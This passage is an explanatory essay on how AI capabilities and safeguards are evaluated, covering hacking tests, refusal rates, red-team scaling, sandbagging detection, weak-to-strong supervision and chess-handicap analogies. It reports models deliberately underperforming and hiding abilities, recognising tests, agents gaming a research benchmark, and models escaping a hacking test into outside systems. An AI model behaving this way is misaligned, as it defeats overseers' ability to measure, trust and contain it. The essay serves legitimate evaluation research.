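| Safeguards switched off | Easier than for a member of the public, but not for a thief who has the model's weights |
| Smaller network, with no cloud systems or real users | Could be either: fewer ways in, but less to search |
| No internet access | Harder, since the model can't look things up |
| Design that follows many good security practices | Harder than a badly maintained network |

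According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC warns that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the NCSC also thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic security standards. The absence of defenders in Zero Energy is little reassurance to a company with poor security, which may have no defenders either.

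### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Zero Energy tests the models without safeguards, but most people will use them with safeguards. OpenAI offers approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses less often, though the company still monitors their use. The results without safeguards are therefore a better guide to what those professionals could do than to what the public could do. They also give an early idea of what will be possible when open-weight models catch up.

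Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish both kinds of result. "Pre-mitigation" tests use a helpful-only model to estimate the harm someone could do if the safeguards failed. "Post-mitigation" tests use the model as the public gets it. Each combination of results calls for a different response:

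| | Safeguarded model refuses dangerous requests | Safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous abilities found** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but the next model will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous abilities found** | May be safe as an online service if the developer protects the weights | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

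A developer can't distinguish the left column from the right if it tests only without safeguards, or the top row from the bottom if it tests only with them.

Bowen and colleagues demonstrated this by testing four models from 2024 on chemistry. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions that were harmless enough for the public versions to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

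| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If 60% is the highest accuracy a developer should accept, o1 and GPT-4o both score too high to be released without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues conclude that o1 might still be safe as an online service, because it usually refused, while GPT-4o needed better safeguards first. A test of knowledge alone would not have shown this difference. If the limit is 80%, all four models are within it, but GPT-4o's safeguards would still be a concern for its successors.

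The experiment is more useful as an illustration of the argument than as a measurement of the models. With only 39 requests, the margin of error on GPT-4o's 50% is about 16 points either way. The requests were also plain questions, so they show how often a model refuses a direct request but not how well it resists attempts to trick it, which Bowen and colleagues recommend testing separately. They go too far in suggesting that Claude and Gemini might have been safe to publish with open weights, since a multiple-choice test in one field is weak evidence of what a model could do with further training and better tools.

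OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in its tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra looks safer than Sol on these figures alone but more dangerous in Zero Energy, because it gives forbidden help less often but the help it gives could do more damage.

Attackers can also try again after a refusal, so a refusal rate of 91.5% doesn't mean that 91.5% of them would fail. With 20 independent tries each, 83% would get through at least once, although fewer would if Astra always refuses the same requests.

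Bowen and colleagues found that few developers published results both with and without safeguards in early 2025, though OpenAI had done so for o1. Google reported only on the safeguarded Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often it still refused. Meta described some hacking tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused requests. A low score from such a model could mean that it lacks the ability or that it refused the task, so evaluators who claim to have switched off the safeguards should also report the remaining refusal rate. Outside testers mostly had access only to the public versions. Access has since improved, at least for AISI, which assessed both the hacking ability and the safeguards of GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

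One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument that its model is safe, either that the model can't do anything dangerous or that it reliably refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also help developers prepare for later models and for the failure of their safeguards. Their reply is strongest for very capable models. AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a developer whose model can solve Zero Energy can't rely on refusals alone.

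Another objection is that a model without safeguards is dangerous and a criminal could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think strict security and limited access can deal with this risk. In July 2026, after they wrote, models in a hacking test broke out and got into Hugging Face's systems, which showed that evaluators also have to keep the model they are testing from escaping. Cutting off its internet access, as AISI did for Zero Energy, removes the most obvious way out.

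## What if the testers are less capable than the model?

AISI's evaluators could see that Astra had solved Zero Energy without being better hackers than it was, because a model either reaches the end of such an attack or it doesn't. Many other abilities are harder to check. If a model writes a research plan or a very long program, a less able tester may not notice that the model could have done much better. Less able testers may also miss weaknesses in a model's safeguards that a cleverer attacker would find.

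Extra hours and staff help only if the testers would succeed eventually. In the earlier example, 2,000 hours gave skilled people a 98% chance of finding a hole. If finding the hole takes an idea that nobody on the team would ever have, the chance is still zero after 200,000 hours. Hiring more people with the same training may not help much, since they will tend to miss the same things.

Testers can make up for a modest difference in ability by taking more time. In the essay for Redwood Research, Clymer points out that a person can spend a week checking something an AI agent produced in five minutes, so human graders may cope until models are far more capable than people.

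### How attacks fail as the target improves

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) measured how quickly a red team becomes less effective as its target becomes more capable than it is. The researchers used language models as the attackers so that they could measure the capability of both sides on the same scale. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models and used them to attack 29 targets, making more than 600 pairs. Each attacker tried to get harmful answers to 50 requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. For each pair, the researchers kept the success rate of the best of four attack methods.

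The measure of capability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score. Against any one target, success usually followed an S-shaped curve, high for attackers much stronger than the target and falling rapidly for attackers weaker than it.

To describe the curve, Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

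*δ* = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

and *a* and *t* are the exam scores of the attacker and the target. For a typical target, the success rate *s* then follows

logit(*s*) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79.

They used this line to forecast the success of a human red teamer, assuming a human score of 89.8%. It gives these success rates against targets of different strengths:

| Target's exam score | Forecast success rate for the human |
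|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% (equal to the human) | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The direction of this forecast is more believable than its numbers. The line leaves out four early Llama models that resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Better attack methods also shift the curve in the attacker's favour, and people have methods that the study didn't include, such as taking a trick that worked on one request and using it on all the others.

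An exam score may also be the wrong measure of an attacker's skill. Scores in social-science subjects such as psychology predicted attack success better than scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that good attackers rely on persuasion, although a correlation can't establish this. If they are right, a developer that recruits only engineers to its red team may be narrowing the gap in technical skill when the gap in persuasion matters more.

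A failed attack by an outmatched red team can still be informative if criminals are equally outmatched, because they will fail too. But criminals can use AI models to attack other AI models, and each new open-weight model gives them a stronger attacker. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend testing existing systems again whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears. A developer could also prepare for this by giving its red team a more capable AI attacker than outsiders can get.

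### Standing in for the model itself

A developer worried that a model might misbehave on its own needs a bounding adversary, which is a stand-in at least as dangerous as the model. Such a stand-in is hard to find if the model is more capable than the red team and might be sandbagging. One option is a copy of the model that the developer has trained to do its best at the dangerous task.

Clymer's argument that such a copy is at least as dangerous as the original depends on what training does to the model:

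1. If the model would underperform on the test, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training penalises it for underperforming.
3. The training removes the behaviour it penalises.

Underperformance may not appear in training if the model holds back on only a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly chooses five for training and five for the test. If the model holds back only on secretly cooperating with other AI systems, there is a 50% chance that this task appears only in the test. Some developers deliberately make the training tasks different from the test tasks to avoid teaching the skill they want to measure, but this gives the model a way to tell training from the test.

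A model may also recognise that it didn't write the demonstrations it is learning from, and cooperate only while it is copying them. One remedy is to insert human passages at irregular points in the model's own writing, so that it can't predict which words come from a person.

Graders can't penalise underperformance they don't recognise. If they can't tell excellent work from adequate work, they will reward both equally, or teach the model to exploit their mistakes. Human demonstrations have a similar limit, because a model that copies a person may learn to do the task only as well as that person. The best approach for a model may also not resemble a human one. For example, Clymer notes that AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did on a benchmark of AI research tasks.

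Even when graders correctly penalise a model for holding back, training may not stop it from doing so. The developer may be able to afford only a few demonstrations. If the model holds back only very rarely, it loses little reward, so training does little to correct it, although one hidden ability could be enough to cause harm. If the model never tries its best approach, training cannot reward that approach. Researchers call this "exploration hacking" when the model does it deliberately. Clymer thinks people can often counter it by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does so.

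Some abilities might not come from direct training. For example, a model might be able to learn from a month of continuous work even though its developer trained it only on tasks lasting a few days. More training on these short tasks might not reveal the ability. A very advanced model might also interfere with training to protect its own goals, but Clymer is unsure whether that would work.

The developer could instead argue that the model isn't sandbagging, by showing that it can't plan such a deception, or that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models and are no worse on dangerous tasks than on similar harmless ones. A model that holds back on only a few tasks may have odd-looking scores, and ordinary training will probably correct one that holds back on many.

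Clymer thought that the models of the time could barely reason about deceiving their testers, but that is harder to assume now. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 already showed models getting better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour.

### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

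Researchers can test Clymer's argument by making a model underperform on purpose and then trying to restore its performance. They know what the model can do, so they can measure how much of that ability they have recovered.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to restore the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on demonstrations in one subject often restored performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

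Bad demonstrations worked much less well, no matter how many there were. Models trained on examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of tests like Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

Rewarding correct answers instead of providing demonstrations often worked, but only if the model sometimes answered correctly to begin with. In mathematics, a model imitating a very weak one found too few correct solutions for the rewards to help much.

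In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the problem harder by not telling the testers which models were underperforming. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on purpose, one on many tasks and the other only on hacking exercises. The remaining three were harmless, but the team gave two of them strange habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to identify the underperformers.

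In a practice round with simpler models, the testers had 40 person-hours, caught one of the two underperformers and cleared all three harmless models. In the real game, they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but judged only one model correctly. They thought each of the harmless models was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and the only model they recommended releasing was an underperformer. Flipping a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

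The rules may have encouraged the testers to overstate their confidence, but their mistakes are still instructive. One harmless model was a copy of a small model, padded to look larger. The testers expected more from a model of that size, so they were suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. An evaluator who overestimates a model could make the same mistake in a real test.

The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. For each task they had time to try, they trained a model on one correct demonstration from a more capable model. This fully restored the performance of the model that underperformed on many tasks. The testers now judged two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to train any model on the hacking exercises. Later analysis showed that a single demonstration would have restored the other underperformer too.

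Training that model on other subjects did not improve its hacking, which is the problem Clymer expects when a model holds back on only a few tasks. This kind of training had worked better on Greenblatt's models. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests didn't restore any hidden performance either, so a helpful-only model may still have abilities that evaluators haven't seen.

The single demonstration also improved some harmless models. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and a small model that the testers used as a trusted reference gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. At noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, because their opponent always made the same moves and they could replay the game in the demonstration.

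How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A harmless model that gains 10 points was probably under-elicited. An evaluator looking for an upper limit would want to count those points, but they would be poor evidence that the model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues advise developers to concentrate on removing possible sandbagging for now, since detecting it is harder. The noughts and crosses score would mislead an evaluator with either aim, because the models had memorised one game rather than learned to play.

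### When the supervisors are weaker too

Evaluators of the world's most capable model can't get demonstrations from a better one. In 2026, Ryd and colleagues, from the MATS research programme, Redwood Research, Oxford and Anthropic, tested what much weaker supervisors could do. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time when told to. Its supervisors were GPT-4o-mini and a still weaker model, Llama 3.1-8B, and the testers also had ten verified answers. The tasks came from mathematics, science and programming. The Decoder gives the results:

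| Training method | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations from GPT-4o-mini | 85–94% |
| Demonstrations from Llama 3.1-8B | 40% on mathematics |
| Ten verified answers as demonstrations | 83–99% |
| Rewards from a weak supervisor, without demonstrations | Almost nothing on mathematics |
| Weak demonstrations first, then rewards | 88–99%, even with Llama 3.1-8B |

Rewards alone failed because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced its supervisor. When the researchers rewarded it only for matching the ten verified answers, it never tried a correct answer, so it never earned a reward. Weak demonstrations broke the model's habit of answering wrongly, so rewards could then reinforce the correct answers it tried.

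This worked only while the model couldn't tell training from real use. In another experiment, the researchers gave it clues about which situation it was in, and recovery with the weaker supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, the model learned to answer correctly during training but underperformed again afterwards. Developers who rely on this method would have to make the prompts, formats and software the same in both settings, which would be difficult for a model that may be used by thousands of companies.

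The result is encouraging, because the team that made the model underperform knew the training methods in advance and could prepare for them. But the tasks were short and had only one step. A model doing a month of research would have many more chances to underperform, perhaps by reading the wrong file or making a subtle error in its reasoning.

In all three experiments, researchers deliberately taught the models to underperform. A model that developed the behaviour by itself might hide it differently and be harder to correct. Clymer thinks success with several kinds of underperformance would make this less worrying. A limit that is harder to overcome is that researchers can only check whether they have recovered an ability they already know about, so they can't use this kind of experiment to look for abilities that nobody has managed to bring out.

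### Choosing a weak supervisor on purpose

Researchers sometimes handicap the testers deliberately by choosing a weak supervisor. People can still judge much of what today's models do but may not be able to judge future models, so the handicap lets researchers practise for a time when models are more capable than any human supervisor.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the method at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it answer new questions. Then they trained a larger model on the small one's answers, including the mistakes. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the weak supervisor recovered:

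gap recovered = (trained − weak) / (strong − weak).

Here "weak" is the supervisor's score, "trained" is the larger model's score after learning from the supervisor, and "strong" is the larger model's score after learning from correct answers. If the three scores are 60, 70 and 80, the gap recovered is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 50%. The research group EleutherAI explains that a larger model that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would recover none of the gap.

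Dividing the middle score by the strong score would make the result look better, since 70 is 88% of 80. Recovery figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers calculated them the same way. The recovery figure is also unreliable when the weak and strong scores are close. Scores of 78, 79 and 80 also give 50%, but an error of one point in the middle score would change the result to 0 or 100%.

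Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which had about ten million times as much training computation as the smallest. The weak supervisor's success depended greatly on the task:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 80% after training that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own answers |
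| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Better results when the researchers trained models of intermediate size in between |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | 10–20 points more after extra training on the conversations |

Predicting people's preferences is probably the closest of these tasks to judging how a model behaves, and the weak supervisors did worst at it.

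Burns and colleagues list several ways in which their experiment differs from supervising a model more capable than people:

- Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, and may reproduce their supervisors' mistakes. The large models in the experiment had no such practice at imitating small ones.
- The large models had probably already seen human answers to similar questions during their original training. Abilities beyond any human's may be harder to bring out, because nobody has written down examples of them.
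- People may make different kinds of mistakes from small models, and future models may learn in different ways from current ones.

They expect the results to be too optimistic because the large models lacked practice at imitation and had already been exposed to human answers. The models also had no reason to hide what they could do, unlike the model in the experiment by Ryd and colleagues.

Calculating the gap recovered also requires the strong score, which requires correct answers. Burns and colleagues had those answers, but nobody will have them for a task that no person can judge. Evaluators could try to estimate the strong score from earlier experiments. If the supervisor scores 60, the trained model scores 70 and those experiments recovered 50% of the gap, the model's full ability would be 60 + 10/0.5, or 80. A recovery of 80% would give an estimate of 72.5, while 10% would give 160,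 which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. The estimate is useful only if the earlier experiments involved very similar tasks and models.

Methods have improved since 2023, partly thanks to AI. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares human and AI researchers on a task similar to the preference task. Two humans spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small open-weight models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

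The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics, but only 47% in programming. Another of their methods made the programming results worse. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that one of the leading methods raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, by only half a point, which could easily be chance.

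Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the larger model to choose that answer. In programming, another agent ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic found these entries only by inspecting the agents' methods, and disqualified them.

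Even the legitimate results benefited from feedback based on the correct answers. The agents never saw those answers, but they could submit unlimited attempts and learned the gap recovered each time. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions reduced cheating only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The 97% therefore shows how well weak supervision can work when someone has the correct answers and uses them to choose the method, but testers who are less capable than the model may not have those answers.

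## Can unlike advantages be measured on one scale?

Evaluators who can't match a model's skill can give their red team more hours, more queries or better tools instead. They need an exchange rate between skill and resources to decide how much more to give. The developer with the 20-hour red team had no such rate, so it couldn't tell what the team's failure meant.

Chess is a good place to look for such a rate. Players have ratings, strong players have long given weaker ones a head start by removing some of their own pieces, and anyone can estimate what a missing piece is worth by counting wins.

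### Elo ratings with a handicap

Chess organisations rate players with the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If player A has rating *R*_A and player B has rating *R*_B, A's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If A's rating is 400 points lower, the exponent is 1 and A's expected score is 1/11, or about 9%.

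Now suppose B plays without one of the pieces. The value of this handicap, *h*, goes on the weaker player's side:

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A − *h*)/400)).

If A's score rises from 9% to 24%, the handicap has made up for half of the 400-point gap, so *h* is 200. If it rises to 50%, the players are even and *h* is 400.

Evaluators can use the same method without rating anyone, by testing a red team with and without help. The help is worth 400 × log₁₀(odds of success with it ÷ odds of success without it) points. Suppose a red team gets answers to 9% of a list of harmful requests in 20 hours, and to 24% when it also has a description of the filters. The description is worth about 200 points. If the team could also have reached 24% by working for 60 hours without the description, the description is worth 40 hours of the team's time.

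Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to attacks by one AI model on another, and it has the same shape as the Elo curve. On their curve, an attacker evenly matched with its target succeeds 31% of the time, which is equivalent to a disadvantage of about 140 Elo points.

All this is useful only if *h* stays roughly the same when the players change. In chess, it doesn't.

### What a missing piece is worth

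In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14, a chess program much stronger than any human. titotal is rated about 1,100 and Stockfish about 3,549, so the formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million in an even game. titotal then removed pieces from Stockfish's side. The second column of the table uses the traditional point values of chess pieces, and the last column applies the formula to the results.

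| Missing from Stockfish's side | Piece value (points) | Games | titotal's win rate | *h* (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 5 | About 50 | About 2% | 1,770 |
| Two bishops | 6 | 4 | About 50% | 2,450 |
| Queen | 9 | 10 | About 90% | 2,830 |

By the traditional values, two bishops are worth only slightly more than a rook, but here they were worth almost 700 Elo points more. titotal attributes this to the rook starting in the corner, where it does little until late in the game. In the opening, titotal was therefore playing Stockfish on nearly equal terms, and by the time the extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the material. Extra staff who join a red team in the last week of a test may also arrive too late to help much.

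These values are rough. Two wins in four games are consistent with a true win rate between 7% and 93%, or about 450 Elo points either way. The formula is also crude for very large gaps, and titotal suspects the real chance of beating Stockfish in an even game is lower than one in 1.3 million. If so, all three handicaps are worth more than the table shows.

The value of a piece also depends on the skill of the player who gets the advantage. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who puts a missing knight at around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is about as good as an international master. Kaufman, rated about 2,400, breaks even with students rated 1,800 when he gives them a knight, so at that level a knight is worth 600 points. A player rated 1,400 can give a knight to one rated 1,100, which makes it worth 300, and for an average eight-year-old it may be worth 50. Weak players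 often lose a piece by mistake, so a one-piece lead doesn't last.

Anyone who applied the 600-point figure to a player rated 1,100 against one rated 1,400 would predict a score of 85% for the weaker player, but according to Kaufman, the match would be even. Evaluators would make the same kind of error if they tested a hacking tool on professionals and assumed it would help novices as much.

### An opponent trained for the handicap

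Stockfish was playing a kind of game it hadn't been built for. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects games against a chess program trained to play with pieces missing. According to the post, the program works by exploiting weaknesses in human play, and a commenter says its developers trained it against programs that imitate human players. It offers 14 handicaps, from playing without its two knights (6 points) to playing without its queen and both rooks (19 of the 39 points a side starts with).

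The author almost always loses to an earlier version that plays without its queen. One commenter, rated about 2,470 in five-minute games on the website Lichess, lost the first few games against that version and needed about 70 games to get above 50%. But titotal beat Stockfish nine times out of ten with the same advantage, despite Lichess ratings of only 1,200 in fast games and 1,600 in slower ones.

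By a rough calculation, the extra queen was worth about 1,250 rating points less against Leela, which had been trained to play without one, than against Stockfish. If titotal's rating for slower games is the right one to use, a player rated about 1,200 would have broken even with the queenless Stockfish. The commenter, rated 2,470, barely broke even with the queenless Leela. The comparison assumes that the two programs are about equally strong with all their pieces. The time limits differed, and the commenter stopped playing once ahead, so the true figure could easily be several hundred points higher or lower.

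A handicap therefore looks more valuable when researchers measure it against an opponent that isn't used to it. Suppose a developer finds that cutting off a model's internet access halves its success at hacking, and decides this is enough for a weaker security team to keep up with it. A later model that has practiced a lot offline may hardly be affected, and the security team will then be outmatched in a test the developer believes is even. A handicap's value can also change quickly. Another commenter says that changes to Leela over about a year had improved it by hundreds of Elo points.

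Training doesn't make up for every handicap. Someone who had played only about 15 ordinary chess games beat the engine Leela within about nine tries when Leela played without its bishops and knights.

The post's author thinks the data overstate Leela's strength, perhaps by a couple of hundred points. People who keep winning may stop playing or choose a harder setting, while those who keep losing stay interested. Leela always moves fast, and people may copy its pace although they have more time. Another reader suggests that people resign early because the games don't affect their ratings. The results of a public red-teaming programme can be biased in much the same way if its best volunteer attackers get bored and leave.

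### Objections to the comparison with chess

titotal wrote about chess because of a broader argument, that people can't expect to win against a more intelligent opponent whatever resources they have. The games against Stockfish are a counterexample, since an amateur with an extra queen won nearly every time. But titotal doesn't think the numbers carry over. A queen gives a player 30% more material than the opponent, and generals have won battles against armies that outnumbered theirs by far more than that.

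Outside chess, the sides can keep secrets, invent new technology or persuade the opponent's allies to defect. titotal expects all of these to favour the more intelligent side. But one side's advantage in resources can be far larger than a queen. A reader of the essay objected that resources are no use to people who don't know they are in a contest, and that a capable AI would not reveal itself while it was still weak. This objection is decisive for a test of whether defenders notice an attack, because a chess player always sees the opponent's moves.

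Removing pieces also leaves the stronger side with fewer options. The novice who beat Leela points out that when Leela has only a king and a rook left, a person can check its few possible moves one by one. A model inside a company network has far more options, even after evaluators take away half its tools.

Elo ratings treat skill as a single quantity. That works fairly well in chess, where players meet many opponents under the same rules. In security, one red team may be excellent at tricking a model with a false story and poor at attacking its filters with scrambled text, while another has the opposite strengths. Which team is stronger depends on the target, so no single rating can describe either.

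The Leela post expresses doubt that the games bear on whether people could safely put a very capable AI to work on research. The main worry is that it takes a great deal of human labour to distinguish good research from research that an AI has made to look good, and nobody has to do that in chess.

### Compute-equivalent gain

AI researchers have a common unit of their own, which is the computation used to train a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it to compare prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. They define the compute-equivalent gain of a technique as follows:

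1. Train a model with an amount of computation *C* and measure its performance.
2. Add the technique and measure again.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training computation that the model would need to perform this well without the technique.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

A technique with a gain of 5 improves the score as much as five times the training computation would. Davidson and colleagues didn't run experiments but worked the gains out from published results, mostly as lower bounds. In one case, a small model that generated 100 answers and let a trained checker pick the best did better than a model that had taken 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 26. Most techniques in their survey came out above 5 and many above 20. A few examples:

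| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times the computation per answer |
| Fine-tuning it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% of the original training |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% of the original training, and 200 times the computation per answer |
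| A scaffold that explores several solutions and learns from failures | Over 10 in programming | About 80 times the computation per answer |

These figures describe models from 2023 or earlier. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so evaluators who add the same techniques today will probably gain less.

The unit becomes unreliable when more training hardly helps. On one mathematics benchmark, fine-tuning combined with a vote among many answers had an estimated gain of 1.2 million, because the estimate assumed that the plain model would improve only very slowly with more computation. Davidson and colleagues found some of their own estimates of this kind implausible. If the plain model could never do the task, for instance because it can't run code, the gain is meaningless.

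Later work has made it harder to quote a single number even where the unit works. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested improvements to the original training rather than techniques applied afterward. They compared the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. They put the difference at about 77 times for the amounts of computation in use in 2017.

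An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold improvement in small models. When they extrapolated along the trend in computation used to train notable models up to 2023, they could account for an improvement of about 3,400-fold, mostly from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. An improvement measured on a small model may therefore be a very poor estimate of the improvement in a leading one.

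Multiplying separate gains can overstate their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the effects of individual changes, they predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but making all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. Davidson and colleagues had suspected that techniques for improving finished models would also show diminishing returns. An evaluator who gives a red team a tool worth a factor of 5 and a scaffold worth a factor of 4 may therefore get less than a 20-fold gain.

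### Human hours and money

For a test with human attackers, hours of work are a more convenient unit than training computation, and most people find them easier to picture. Clymer and colleagues' safety case uses hours when it relates a red team's effort to the number of requests answered. Evaluators can also measure a tool's advantage by the hours it saves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people an AI model and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model saved about 3.6 hours on this task.

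But the same increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

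The number of human hours a task takes also depends on who does it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would change the models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 10 hours could be anything from about 4 to 23. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, so human hours are better for following a trend than for deciding whether a red team has had enough time.

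The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different problem, that a longer time horizon may partly reflect higher spending. If the horizon triples and the cost of a run also triples, the model costs the same relative to a person as before. If the cost instead grows sixfold, the model has become twice as expensive relative to a person, and a chart of hours alone would not show that increase.

Money covers more kinds of resource, since wages, tokens and computer time all have prices. METR (2026) proposed comparing people and AI agents by an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both make the same progress. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the person does on larger ones. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work,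 or roughly $2,500. Some older agents made no real progress, so their horizon was zero. The best had horizons of up to about $3,000.

The exchange rate between spending on an agent and spending on people changes with the size of the improvement. Imagine an agent that improves the program by 1% for $500 and by 1.2% for $3,000, and then finds nothing more. People would need $2,500 for the first 1%, so a dollar spent on the agent does as much as five spent on people. At 1.2%, the two are equal, because people would also need $3,000. A 2% improvement has no exchange rate, because this agent can't reach it at any budget. METR (2026) explains in a separate note that a single ratio works at every score only if one side always needs the same multiple of the other's budget.

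METR thinks agents fall behind at large budgets because they can find only certain kinds of improvement, so running an agent a second time mostly finds the same ones.

The price put on a resource also depends on who is using it. METR valued an hour of skilled work at $150, but a lone attacker working in the evenings may not count the time as a cost.

### What equal computation leaves unequal

Evaluators who can't agree on an exchange rate may instead give both sides the same amount of one resource. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well AI models and experts choose experiments and interpret the results, and gave both sides equal computation for those experiments. Each side worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data, and had 40 hours on one powerful processor. The same separate AI agent ran everyone's experiments and reported back, so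 neither side wrote the code.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best attempt on each as the standard. They then compared the processor time each side needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because the results varied greatly between problems.

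The same runs look much closer when judged by their final results. Opus 5.5 improved on a simple starting solution by only 14% more than the best experts did. An evaluator who wanted an even match could have cut the model's processor time to about 17 hours (40/2.3), but wouldn't know whether giving the experts 92 hours would have the same effect. Jaffe and Sherburn saw no clear sign that a larger budget would have let the experts overtake the models.

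Processor time was equal, but other things were not:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time allowed | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Average cost of a run | $282 | $9,123 |
| Experiments proposed per run | 24 | 49 |

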